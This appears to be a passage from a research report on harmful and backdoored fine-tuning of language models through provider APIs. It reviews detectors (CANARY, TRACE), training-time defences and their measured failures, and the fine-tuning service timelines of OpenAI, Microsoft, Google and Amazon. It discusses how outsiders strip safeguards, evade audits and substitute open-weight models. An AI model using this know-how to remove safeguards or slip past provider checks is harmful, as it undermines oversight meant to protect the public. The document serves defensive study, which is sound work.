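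Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the agent always caught half of the attacks and caught each of the others 12.4 per cent of the time, which keeps the average at 56.2 per cent. An outsider who picks an attack at random and tries it three times now has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, instead of 82 per cent, because repeating an attack that the agent always catches is useless. An outsider who knows which attacks are hard to catch has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding on the first job. The true figure could therefore be above or below 82 per cent, depending on what the outsider knows.

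Outsiders also learn from rejections, but the provider can compare each new file with those it has already rejected. It can repeat an audit too. The agent's scores vary between audits of the same job, so a second audit may catch what the first missed.

### Internal states and weight changes

The auditing agent saw only the models' answers. A provider also has the weights of the base model and the variant, so it can measure how fine-tuning changed the model's internals. Egler and colleagues suggest adding such measurements to the agent's tools, and several groups have since built detectors that use only these measurements.

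*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal states of the base model and the variant. The detector runs the same 10 to 30 prompts through both, records each model's internal state at a middle layer, and takes the difference. A second, smaller network splits that difference into many separate features. The detector discards the features that mostly reflect writing style and uses the size of what remains as the score. It doesn't need examples of harmful behaviour or generated answers.

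Parekh's main tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, and training data that mixed harmful medical advice with good advice. The detector separated contaminated variants from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), even when only 1 per cent of the training examples were harmful. A method that checked the generated text for harm detected nothing when the share of harmful examples was below 7.5 per cent. Training on a harmless new persona or on random text did not set off the detector, so it was responding to more than the fact that the model had changed.

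The abstract gives the perfect score for four models, but the results in the paper are weaker. With 5 per cent harmful data, the detector scored at least 0.95 on three models and about 0.82 on the fourth. Parekh attributes the lower result to the much wider spread of that model's scores after clean training. The detector also did worse, at 0.82 to 0.86, on low-rank fine-tuning, a common and cheaper method that restricts how the weights can change. All four models had between 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Parekh names models of 70 billion or more as the most important untested case. The alarm threshold is meant to keep the false positive rate below 2.5 per cent, which could still mean up to 250 false alarms among 10,000 harmless jobs.

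Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use the change in the weights and don't run the variant at all. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the kind in which a model learns from example answers.) For each base model they first train a set of reference variants. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics. Subtracting the base model's weights from a variant's gives its weight change. Let *H* be the average change in the harmful references, and *N* the average in the harmless ones, with refusal and ordinary tasks counting equally. The detector, called TRACE, then looks for the two numbers *a* and *b*, neither below zero, that make *aH* + *bN* as close as possible to the weight change of an unknown variant. The score is

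*a* / (*a* + *b*)

so a variant that changed in much the same way as the harmful references scores close to 1.

Across four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, TRACE's score rose steadily with the share of harmful training examples. TRACE distinguished harmful variants from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.718 when 1 per cent of the data was harmful, 0.843 at 2 per cent and 0.995 at 5 per cent, and it made no mistakes at 10 per cent and above. It also worked on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the scores stayed in the same order when the team trained two of the smaller models on 10,000 mixed examples instead of 100.

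One control is relevant to a complaint that honest customers make about data screening. The team trained pairs of variants on the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. TRACE gave the refusing variants much lower scores, with an AUROC of 0.998 at 5 per cent. It measured what the model had learned to do with the requests, whereas a filter that reacts to subject matter could flag both files. A detector like TRACE might help a customer like Ayala, whose classifier needed violent texts, although Bao and colleagues did not test classifiers.

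The original version of TRACE failed to detect backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.232, well below chance, so it tended to rate backdoored variants as safer than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored reference variants for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.721, though it ranged from 0.563 on one model to 0.990 on another. With eight references it reached only about 0.35, so a provider would need many examples from a family of attacks to detect that family. Adding these references also made TRACE somewhat worse at part of its original task.

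TRACE's 0.995 and the auditing agent's 56.2 per cent measure different things. TRACE's main tests used openly harmful answers from public safety datasets, which ordinary screening has the best chance of catching. The agent was tested on attacks that had already passed such screening. Apart from the backdoors, TRACE has no published results on disguised data like this. Bao and colleagues also leave out multi-stage training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

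CANARY did worse than TRACE in the one comparison of the two detectors. Bao and colleagues rebuilt CANARY from Parekh's description because no official code was available. It scored between 0.66 and 0.73 in their four main settings, while TRACE scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The test doesn't show whether CANARY's scores dropped because the models were larger than Parekh's, because most of the training was low-rank, or because the rebuilt version may differ from the original. Whatever the cause, CANARY's perfect score on a half-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

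Combining evidence from internal states and weight changes may help. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses both to find models whose safeguards someone has removed, and it caught 53 of 57 such models that were publicly available. It missed a model that its authors had fine-tuned to evade it. The 57 were open-weight models, and people who publish a model without safeguards usually have no reason to hide what they did, whereas an outsider using a provider's service does.

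Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, internal states and outputs on backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method used weight changes to produce lists of words associated with the fine-tuning, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. This result overstates how useful the lists would be in a real audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would not. They also trained control variants on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections reflected the prompts rather than the backdoor. Studies without such controls could easily miss this error. No method withstood both of the main evasions the researchers tested.

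Two earlier methods check individual requests to a deployed variant, which makes them closer to monitoring than to auditing. The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flags any request that activates them unusually strongly. On backdoored models, it caught 93 to 100 per cent of the requests that triggered the backdoor, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary requests. When Bao and colleagues adapted it to judge whole variants, a task it was not designed for, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trains small classifiers on a model's internal states. These detected one class of covert attack with over 99 per cent accuracy and also recognised versions of the attack that were not in their training data, but the study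 did not test them on a different class of covert attack.

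## Training methods meant to keep safeguards in place

An audit looks for damage after training. The provider also runs the training, so it can change how the customer's data alters the model and reduce the damage a harmful file does. It can treat every job the same way, so it doesn't have to work out which customers are malicious. Such a defence would make it harder for an outsider trying to remake a variant to meet the fourth condition, that training removes the safeguards.

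### Adding a safety term

In ordinary fine-tuning, the provider changes the weights in many small updates to reduce the task loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the answers in the customer's file. The task loss takes no account of safeguards. A common remedy is to add a second number:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The safety loss rises as the model moves away from safe behaviour, and the provider chooses λ, the weight on this loss. If λ is zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning. If it is very high, the model stays safe but learns little from the customer's data.

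Suppose the provider trains the coffee-machine firm's model this way. At each update, the provider computes the task loss on a few of the firm's conversations and the safety loss on a few harmful requests it supplies, then changes the weights to reduce their sum. The firm never sees the harmful requests.

The simplest safety loss measures how poorly the model predicts refusals to those requests. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tie the model's internal states to fixed examples instead. Before training, the provider runs a few harmful requests (eight in the main tests) through the original model. For each request *x* it saves the final internal state *h*₀(*x*), the last set of numbers the model computes before it chooses a word. During training it runs the same requests through the changing model, which gives *h*(*x*), and the safety loss is the average of

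‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

over the requests, that is, the squared distance between the new state and the saved one.

Lu and colleagues chose the final state because there are many ways around a restriction placed earlier in the model. When they limited how far the weights could move, the share of harmful answers still rose from 8 to 73 per cent, while the distance from the original weights barely changed. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and tying the states in an earlier layer also failed, apparently because the later layers could undo the effect.

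In their main test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on files of up to 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After ordinary training, 70.7 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. With the safety term, the figure was 5.7 per cent, and the model did about as well on the harmless tasks. The defence also worked on one of those tasks when 30 per cent of the data was harmful, and it worked against a backdoor. It added only about 7 per cent to the resources needed for training. These results may not carry over to real attacks, because the provider's requests, the attacker's examples and the test questions all came from separate parts of the same public dataset, and an attacker's data could look quite different from the provider's requests.

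Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, set a harder test, using files that contained only harmful examples. They had noticed that a damaged model can start to refuse and then help anyway. In one experiment, the model put the probability of a refusal above 90 per cent at the start of its answers to 32 harmful requests, but still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Their method, SafeHold, therefore uses two safety terms. One keeps the probabilities for the first word close to those of the original model, and the other trains the model to complete its refusal.

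In tests of SafeHold, five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates. The undefended models then complied with 95 per cent of requests for malicious code on average, while the models trained with SafeHold complied with 23 per cent. SafeHold caused little overcaution, as the models refused only 2.7 per cent of harmless requests. But a 23 per cent compliance rate still gives a determined user a good chance of success, because they can rephrase a refused request and try again.

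Tian and colleagues also ran five existing defences, including the one from *Safety Anchor*, through the same test. The best of the five did 24.3 percentage points worse than SafeHold, so the *Safety Anchor* method must have let through at least 47 per cent of requests, compared with about 6 per cent in the test reported in *Safety Anchor*. The gap may be due to the fully harmful files, the different kind of request, or the way Tian and colleagues implemented the rival methods. A defence's score in the paper that introduces it is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. That applies to SafeHold too, which nobody outside its team appears to have tested yet.

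### Setting a limit on harm

A weighted sum controls only the average safety loss, and an average can hide serious failures. Suppose a provider checks 100 safety examples and tolerates an average increase in loss of 0.1. If 90 examples stay the same and ten get worse by 0.9, the average increase is 0.09 and the model passes, even though it has become much less safe on a tenth of the examples. (These figures are invented.)

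Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of examples that get worse. Their condition is

share of safety examples whose loss has risen by more than τ ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 5 per cent, so the model in the example above would fail. At each update, the method computes the weight change from the customer's data. It applies this change unmodified unless doing so would push the model towards breaking the limit too quickly, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The limit determines the size of the correction, so there is no λ to choose.

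In practice the limit is less strict than it sounds. The share jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold, which makes it awkward to use in training, so the method instead uses a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the share. At each update, the method estimates this quantity from a small sample, so the estimate can be wrong. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time each update takes.

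Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models, training each for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They first gave each model some safety training of their own. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer when the other half of the data taught the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| | As released | After added safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the limit |
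|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 |

The limit kept each model about as harmful as it was before training on the harmful data. But the added safety training had already made two of the three models more harmful than the versions their developers released, and a method that preserves the starting level can't repair that. A provider that starts with a well-trained model might get much better results, though the experiment doesn't test this.

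The limit can also make the model learn less from harmless data. When the harmless half of the data consisted of school mathematics problems, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 27 per cent of the test problems after training with the limit and 63 per cent after ordinary training. The provider would presumably apply the method to everyone, so honest customers would be affected too.

### Freezing layers

If the safeguards depend on certain layers, a provider can also freeze those layers during fine-tuning, so that the customer's data changes only the others.

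Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find the relevant layers, they took a model that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning and restored the original internal state at a single layer, trying each layer in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when the restored layer was around the middle. They then took a fresh copy, froze the first 18 of its 32 layers, and repeated the attack.

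Freezing the layers did not preserve refusals when models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 to 96 per cent of harmful requests before the attack and at most 1 per cent after it, whether or not layers were frozen. The other five models' refusal rates also ended close to zero. In the frozen version of Llama, the damage had moved well above the frozen layers, and restoring the original state brought refusals back only at layers 27 and 28.

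The freeze looks more effective by a different measure. A classifier for unsafe answers flagged fewer of them on all six models, because some answers carried warnings or avoided the harmful content without openly refusing. The benefit varied widely between models. On OLMo-2-13B, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent, depending on the run, while on Llama-3.1-8B it stayed near 90 per cent.

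Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. When 5 per cent of a mixed file was harmful, Llama still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and learned the harmless task. At 15 per cent, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. A provider could use freezing to protect a customer whose file contains a few bad examples by accident. It would do little against a deliberate attacker, who can choose how much of the file is harmful.

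### Defences built in before release

The provider of an open-weight model cannot control later training, so it has to build any defence into the weights before release. Some methods train the model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights. Others simulate an attack and train the model to resist it. A third kind tries to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, trying up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it met a harmful request. On every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Five of the 21 models already had special defences. The team then added seven defences to each of three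 models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a loss of ability.

The defences did better against an attack limited to 64 updates and 2 per cent harmful data. Under this attack, Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster had a harmfulness score of 0.56 using the settings from Booster's original paper, and 0.07 after the team adjusted them. The same adjustment helped less on Llama-3-8B, where the score fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and of the other defence the team adjusted.

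*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against longer training. It applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 updates, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end of training.

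The increases varied in size across the 72 results. The smallest was 0.022, and a defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had already weakened Zephyr before the attack, when it scored 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. In several other runs, the attack damaged the model's abilities as it removed the safeguards, which makes the resulting model less useful to an attacker. The team ran each combination once.

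*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. It describes PATCHER, which trains a model against much longer simulated attacks than earlier methods did. With PATCHER, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, compared with 56 per cent without it. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71 and 76 per cent. The protection seems to depend heavily on the data the attacker chooses.

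### Whether the failures carry over to hosted models

Unlike the provider of an open-weight model, a hosted provider controls every fine-tuning update, so it can apply a safety term at any of them. The six defences in *A Few Steps Further* all act before release, so its 72 runs are not evidence against SafeHold or the other methods that work during training.

The open-weight results are still relevant here because a hosted provider might use the same defences. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) models a provider that runs a fine-tuning service but defends the model only before the customer's data arrives. *Antibody* (2026) defends the model both before and after the data arrives, so only part of its method would still apply if the weights were released. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which the provider releases most of the weights but freezes or encrypts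 a small part that matters for safety. It excludes attackers who remove or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

| | Who controls the training | When the defence acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Provider | During training |
| Tian and colleagues | Provider | During training |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Whoever applies the limit, so in practice a provider | During training |
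| Lee and colleagues, freezing test | Provider | During training |
| *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* | Provider | Before the data arrives |
| *Gradient Immunity* | Attacker, except for a protected part | Before release, through a part that stays fixed |
| Hossain and colleagues | Attacker | Before release |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Attacker | Before release |
| PATCHER | Attacker | Before release |

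Vaccine and Booster, two of the six defences that eroded in the open-weight runs, also failed in Lu and colleagues' hosted test, even though it lasted only about 630 updates, less than a fifth of the length of the open-weight runs. Both let through about 62 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 71 per cent for ordinary training. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests on Qwen-3.5-4B, the two defences left the model more harmful than no defence did.

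Lee and colleagues' finding that freezing layers fails applies directly to hosted services, because they assumed a provider that decides which layers can change. They also repaired damaged models after training by removing the largest parts of the weight change, which restored most refusals on four models. An attacker who altered the training objective completely defeated this repair on Llama-3.1-8B, but that attack is less relevant to a hosted service, where a customer who can only upload data can't change the objective. Longer training also weakened the repair, but a provider can limit how long training runs.

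A provider can cap the number of updates and the learning rate, but it is hard to set caps that stop attackers and still let honest customers train their models. If each update used eight conversations, 64 updates would take the coffee-machine firm through its 500 conversations about once, and many customers need several passes. The cap would also have to cover later jobs that continue training the same variant. Without a further defence, even a strict cap might achieve little, because ten harmful examples were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

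The open-weight studies don't show where the cap should be. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch (1,125 updates). But they planned each run for three epochs and started it gently, so the early results don't show how much damage an attack designed to be short could do. Hossain and colleagues tested a short attack, but they reduced the number of updates and the share of harmful data together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the number of updates, which is the only one of the two that a provider directly controls. A provider also can't assume that a low share of bad data is harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of some poisoned data. In one test, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when a cue from the poisoned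 examples was present.

None of these studies tested a defence inside a commercial service. The researchers trained open-weight models themselves and simulated the hosted case by restricting what the customer could do. The largest model used to test methods that work during training had 14 billion parameters. The studies don't identify a provider that uses any of these defences, and the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe to customers take place before and after training. A provider could still be using one without disclosing it.

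If a provider adopted such a method, it could stop a published fine-tuning recipe from working even if the provider didn't recognise the recipe. An outsider could upload the same file, choose the same base model and settings, and receive a variant that still refuses most harmful requests. The outsider would then have to find data that gets past the new defence.

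## Which closed models outsiders can fine-tune, and how long variants last

A provider's checks and training defences matter only while it accepts fine-tuning jobs, and fine-tuned variants last only as long as their base model. As of December 2026, OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, while Google is opening its service to newer models. Amazon has retired the only Claude model that customers are known to have fine-tuned.

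### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027.

Under the July rule, a company could continue training models only if it was still using one it had already trained. A company that had trained ten models in 2025 and then abandoned them lost the right to train another.

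Existing variants work until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions retire on 14 January 2027, so a variant trained on the last possible day will work for about a week. Variants of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down earlier, with their base models, on 23 October 2026, according to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

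OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting them has become cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention misuse, and there is no good reason to read the closure as a response to the published attacks, though it blocks outsiders whatever the motive.

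OpenAI announced the January shutdown of the base models on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice, which isn't by itself a sign of a safety problem. A research team that relies on a hosted variant therefore can't count on having six months to finish its experiments.

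OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but it has said that it will add no new models to the fine-tuning service before the service closes. Customers who lose a variant therefore can't train a new one on the recommended model. A customer with variants of GPT-4.1 mini asked in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on them had been wasted.

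### Microsoft's later dates

Microsoft sells many of the same OpenAI models through its own cloud but sets its own retirement dates. It retires fine-tuned models in two phases, first ending training and later ending use of the variants. Under the schedule in place in June 2026, new customers could train GPT-4.1 until the base model's retirement on 14 October 2026, while existing customers could train it until at least 14 April 2027 and use the resulting variants until 14 October 2027.

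If the coffee-machine firm trained a GPT-4.1 variant at OpenAI on 15 December 2026, the variant would last 30 days. If the firm was already a fine-tuning customer at Microsoft, it could train on the same conversations there and keep the variant for ten months.

It's not entirely clear who counts as an existing customer. For ordinary use of a model being phased out, Microsoft checks whether a particular subscription has ever deployed that version, and a new subscription at the same organisation doesn't inherit access. If Microsoft applies the same test to fine-tuning, even a long-standing customer could be denied access for a new project.

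Microsoft has already extended its fine-tuning deadlines once. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) told existing customers in February 2026 that they could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use their variants until 31 March 2027. By June, Microsoft had moved these dates to 1 April and 1 October 2027. In February, training on GPT-4.1 was due to end for everyone when the base model retired, but Microsoft later extended that too, so it would have been wrong to conclude in February that GPT-4.1 recipes would stop working by the end of the year.

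Microsoft also offers one newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, for reinforcement fine-tuning. In May 2026 it described this service as "gated GA", meaning a finished product for approved customers only. A recipe made of example conversations could not be reused directly, because reinforcement fine-tuning needs a way to score answers.

### Google's newer models

Google is making more models available for fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google began limited fine-tuning support for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 20 May 2026 and opened a public preview on 22 June that added Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models became generally available for supervised fine-tuning on 19 October, together with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash has been in preview since June.

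Access was narrower at first. In *Allowlist request*, a June post on Google's developer forum, Dev_Team1 could see only Gemini 2.5 models in the tuning menu, asked for approval to tune 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was told to contact a sales representative. General availability seems to have ended the need for approval. The same release notes restrict other products, such as the cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4, to approved customers, but mention no such restriction on tuning these four models. An ordinary Google Cloud customer who passes the account and data checks can therefore probably tune them.

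Google Cloud blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, one month before retiring it, and the model is unavailable after retirement. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a retirement date of 19 May 2027 or later, so new users should be able to get access until at least 19 April. Retirement dates for the older Gemini 2.5 models are less clear. In September 2026, a customer with a tuned version of 2.5 Flash-Lite pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that one Google page gave a date of 20 October while another gave none.

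A variant may also end with its base model because it can't run without that model. In supervised fine-tuning, Google Cloud trains additional parameters, and the finished variant combines them with the original model. Amazon trains a separate copy of the base model, which shouldn't have this limitation, but Amazon still retires variants on the same date as the base model.

### Claude on Amazon's service

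Customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from many developers. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a preview in July 2024, limited to Amazon's Oregon region and to customers who requested access. Fine-tuning became generally available on 1 November 2024. Anthropic said its technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. The jailbreak-tuning results for the same model show that it did not do so against skilled attackers.

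Amazon stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs for a model once the model enters its retirement period, called "Legacy". Customers can keep using existing variants, and even create new deployments of them, until the base model reaches its end of life, but they may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 10 March 2026 as the start of Claude 3 Haiku's Legacy period and 10 September as its end of life in Oregon and most other regions. The last regions followed in November. Fine-tuning had been generally available for a little over 16 months when the Legacy period began.

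Under Amazon's rule, fine-tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku had ended ten weeks before Sawers wrote, in May 2026, that Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning of Claude. Amazon does not appear to have made any later Claude model available for fine-tuning.

Amazon's retirement rule can also close the exact route with little warning. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a retirement period of either six months or 45 days. When that period begins, Amazon tells customers the end date and stops accepting new training jobs. A customer may therefore have no time to train one last variant, whereas OpenAI gave its active customers eight months.

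### Who can still train what

The table shows the situation at the start of December 2026, using each company's latest dates. Microsoft's dates come from its June schedule and may have changed since.

| Base model | Service | Who may tune it | Last date for new jobs | End of service for variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Customers who have fine-tuned before and met the July activity rule | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
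| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Nobody | By April 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, including mini and nano | Microsoft | Existing customers | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Microsoft | Existing customers | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | Microsoft | Existing customers | 16 April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-5, reinforcement only | Microsoft | Approved customers | 6 February 2027 or later | Not listed |
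| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Customers generally | 19 April 2027 or later, for newcomers | 19 May 2027 or later |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | Customers generally | One month before retirement, for newcomers | When the base model retires |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon | Nobody | 10 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 in most regions |

### Comparison with the strongest public models

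Removing a model's safeguards doesn't make it much more capable, so a variant's usefulness to an attacker usually depends on how capable its base model is. The age and size of the models on offer therefore limit what an outsider can get from a fine-tuning service.

The models OpenAI lets outsiders fine-tune are well behind its newest ones. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families without opening either to self-serve fine-tuning.

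The time gap is much smaller for Google. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, less than six weeks before Gemini 4 Argon, which it describes as its frontier model. But Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, just as Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model when customers could tune it. Google's release notes list no tuning for Argon, the other three Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), or Claude Fable 5.2, which Google also hosts.

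Exact re-derivability is therefore mostly irrelevant to ordinary customers of the strongest public models. They can't remake a variant of Gemini 4 Argon because no service lets them fine-tune it. If a variant exists, its makers probably work for the provider or have a special arrangement with it.

That could change in 2027. Google took 11 weeks to open Gemini 3.8 Flash to general tuning, and Argon had been out for less than six weeks when the late-November release notes came out. But Google never announced tuning for Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash, so tuning does not reliably follow a new model's release.

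The published attacks on commercial services predate Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they don't establish that outsiders could remove its safeguards.

### A GPT-4.1 variant with public data

Suppose a team trained a dangerous variant of GPT-4.1 in 2025 and published its full recipe, which still passes the provider's checks. These generous assumptions make the variant unusually easy for an outsider to remake. If the outsider can't remake it on a given date, someone without the recipe couldn't either.

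In 2025, any customer whom OpenAI or Microsoft accepted could have tried harmful fine-tuning. Microsoft made GPT-4.1 available for fine-tuning within about two weeks of the model's release. The next table shows how access differs for three kinds of outsider.

| Date | New to both services | Active fine-tuning customer at OpenAI only | Existing fine-tuning customer at Microsoft only |
|---|---|---|---|
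| Late 2025 | Yes, at either | Yes, at either | Yes, at either |
| June 2026 | Yes, at Microsoft | Yes, at either | Yes, at Microsoft |
| December 2026 | No | Yes, at OpenAI | Yes, at Microsoft |
| February 2027 | No | No | Yes, at Microsoft |
| November 2027 | No | No | No |

The cost of an exact remake, *E*(*a*, *t*), is the lowest cost at any service open to that actor. If *E*ₛ(*a*, *t*) is the cost through service *s*, then

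*E*(*a*, *t*) = minₛ *E*ₛ(*a*, *t*)

and *E* becomes infinite only when the last service closes to that actor. For a newcomer this happened on 14 October 2026, five months after OpenAI stopped accepting newcomers. A team that checked only OpenAI's timetable would have declared its variant safe from newcomers too early. Switching services was not much of an obstacle, either. In its announcement about GPT-4o, Microsoft invited developers to bring their training data and reuse their existing OpenAI code.

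By late 2026 few organisations could still remake the variant, though the exact number is unknown. The best public clue is davevoutila's statement in February that "hundreds of customers" had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at Microsoft. The number for GPT-4.1 could be quite different, and OpenAI doesn't give one in its timetable. A few hundred organisations may employ many people, any of whom might have access to the company's account. But the provider knows these customers and has a history of their activity.

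After 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to remake the variant through OpenAI's self-serve service. Eight days later, the original will stop working. The team will still have its training file and any answers it saved, but neither it nor an auditor will be able to query the variant. Graham and colleagues face this with the GPT-4.1 variants in their study of political leanings. The shutdown stops outsiders from copying a dangerous variant, but it also stops other researchers from checking what its makers reported.

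None of this settles whether the recipe is safe to publish, because an outsider could also try the same data on an open-weight model.

### Dedicated capacity and private arrangements

The closing dates have exceptions. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by asking its sales team for dedicated capacity, which is computing power they buy and don't share with other customers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned versions or new training. Its January deadline applies to self-serve jobs, so it doesn't rule out training that OpenAI arranges directly with a customer.

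Amazon lets customers keep using a model after its end of life if they have a private arrangement with the model's developer, which for Claude 3 Haiku is Anthropic. Google's retirement dates apply to its cloud platform, and Google Cloud warns that a model may remain available longer through the separate Gemini API. However, a variant trained on the cloud platform may not be available through that API, and the API may not accept new fine-tuning jobs.

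These exceptions probably let few additional people remake a dangerous variant. Someone who wants an exception would have to negotiate with the company whose safeguards they intend to remove, and an anonymous newcomer is unlikely to succeed. The exceptions matter more for an established customer with a large contract or a research team that wants to keep its own variant running.

A provider may also still have a model's weights after retiring it. If OpenAI later reopened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning, a recipe from 2025 could work again, although it would have to pass the checks in place by then.

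## Open-weight models as substitutes for a closed variant

An outsider who can no longer train GPT-4.1 can still download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and ask it the same questions. If the answers are equally useful, the outsider has functionally re-derived the closed variant without an OpenAI account. Whether this works depends on how good open-weight models are at the task and how much of that ability an outsider can bring out.

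Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is usually easy, since the defences that developers build in against retraining have mostly failed under thorough attack. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in the comparison.

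### Measuring the gap

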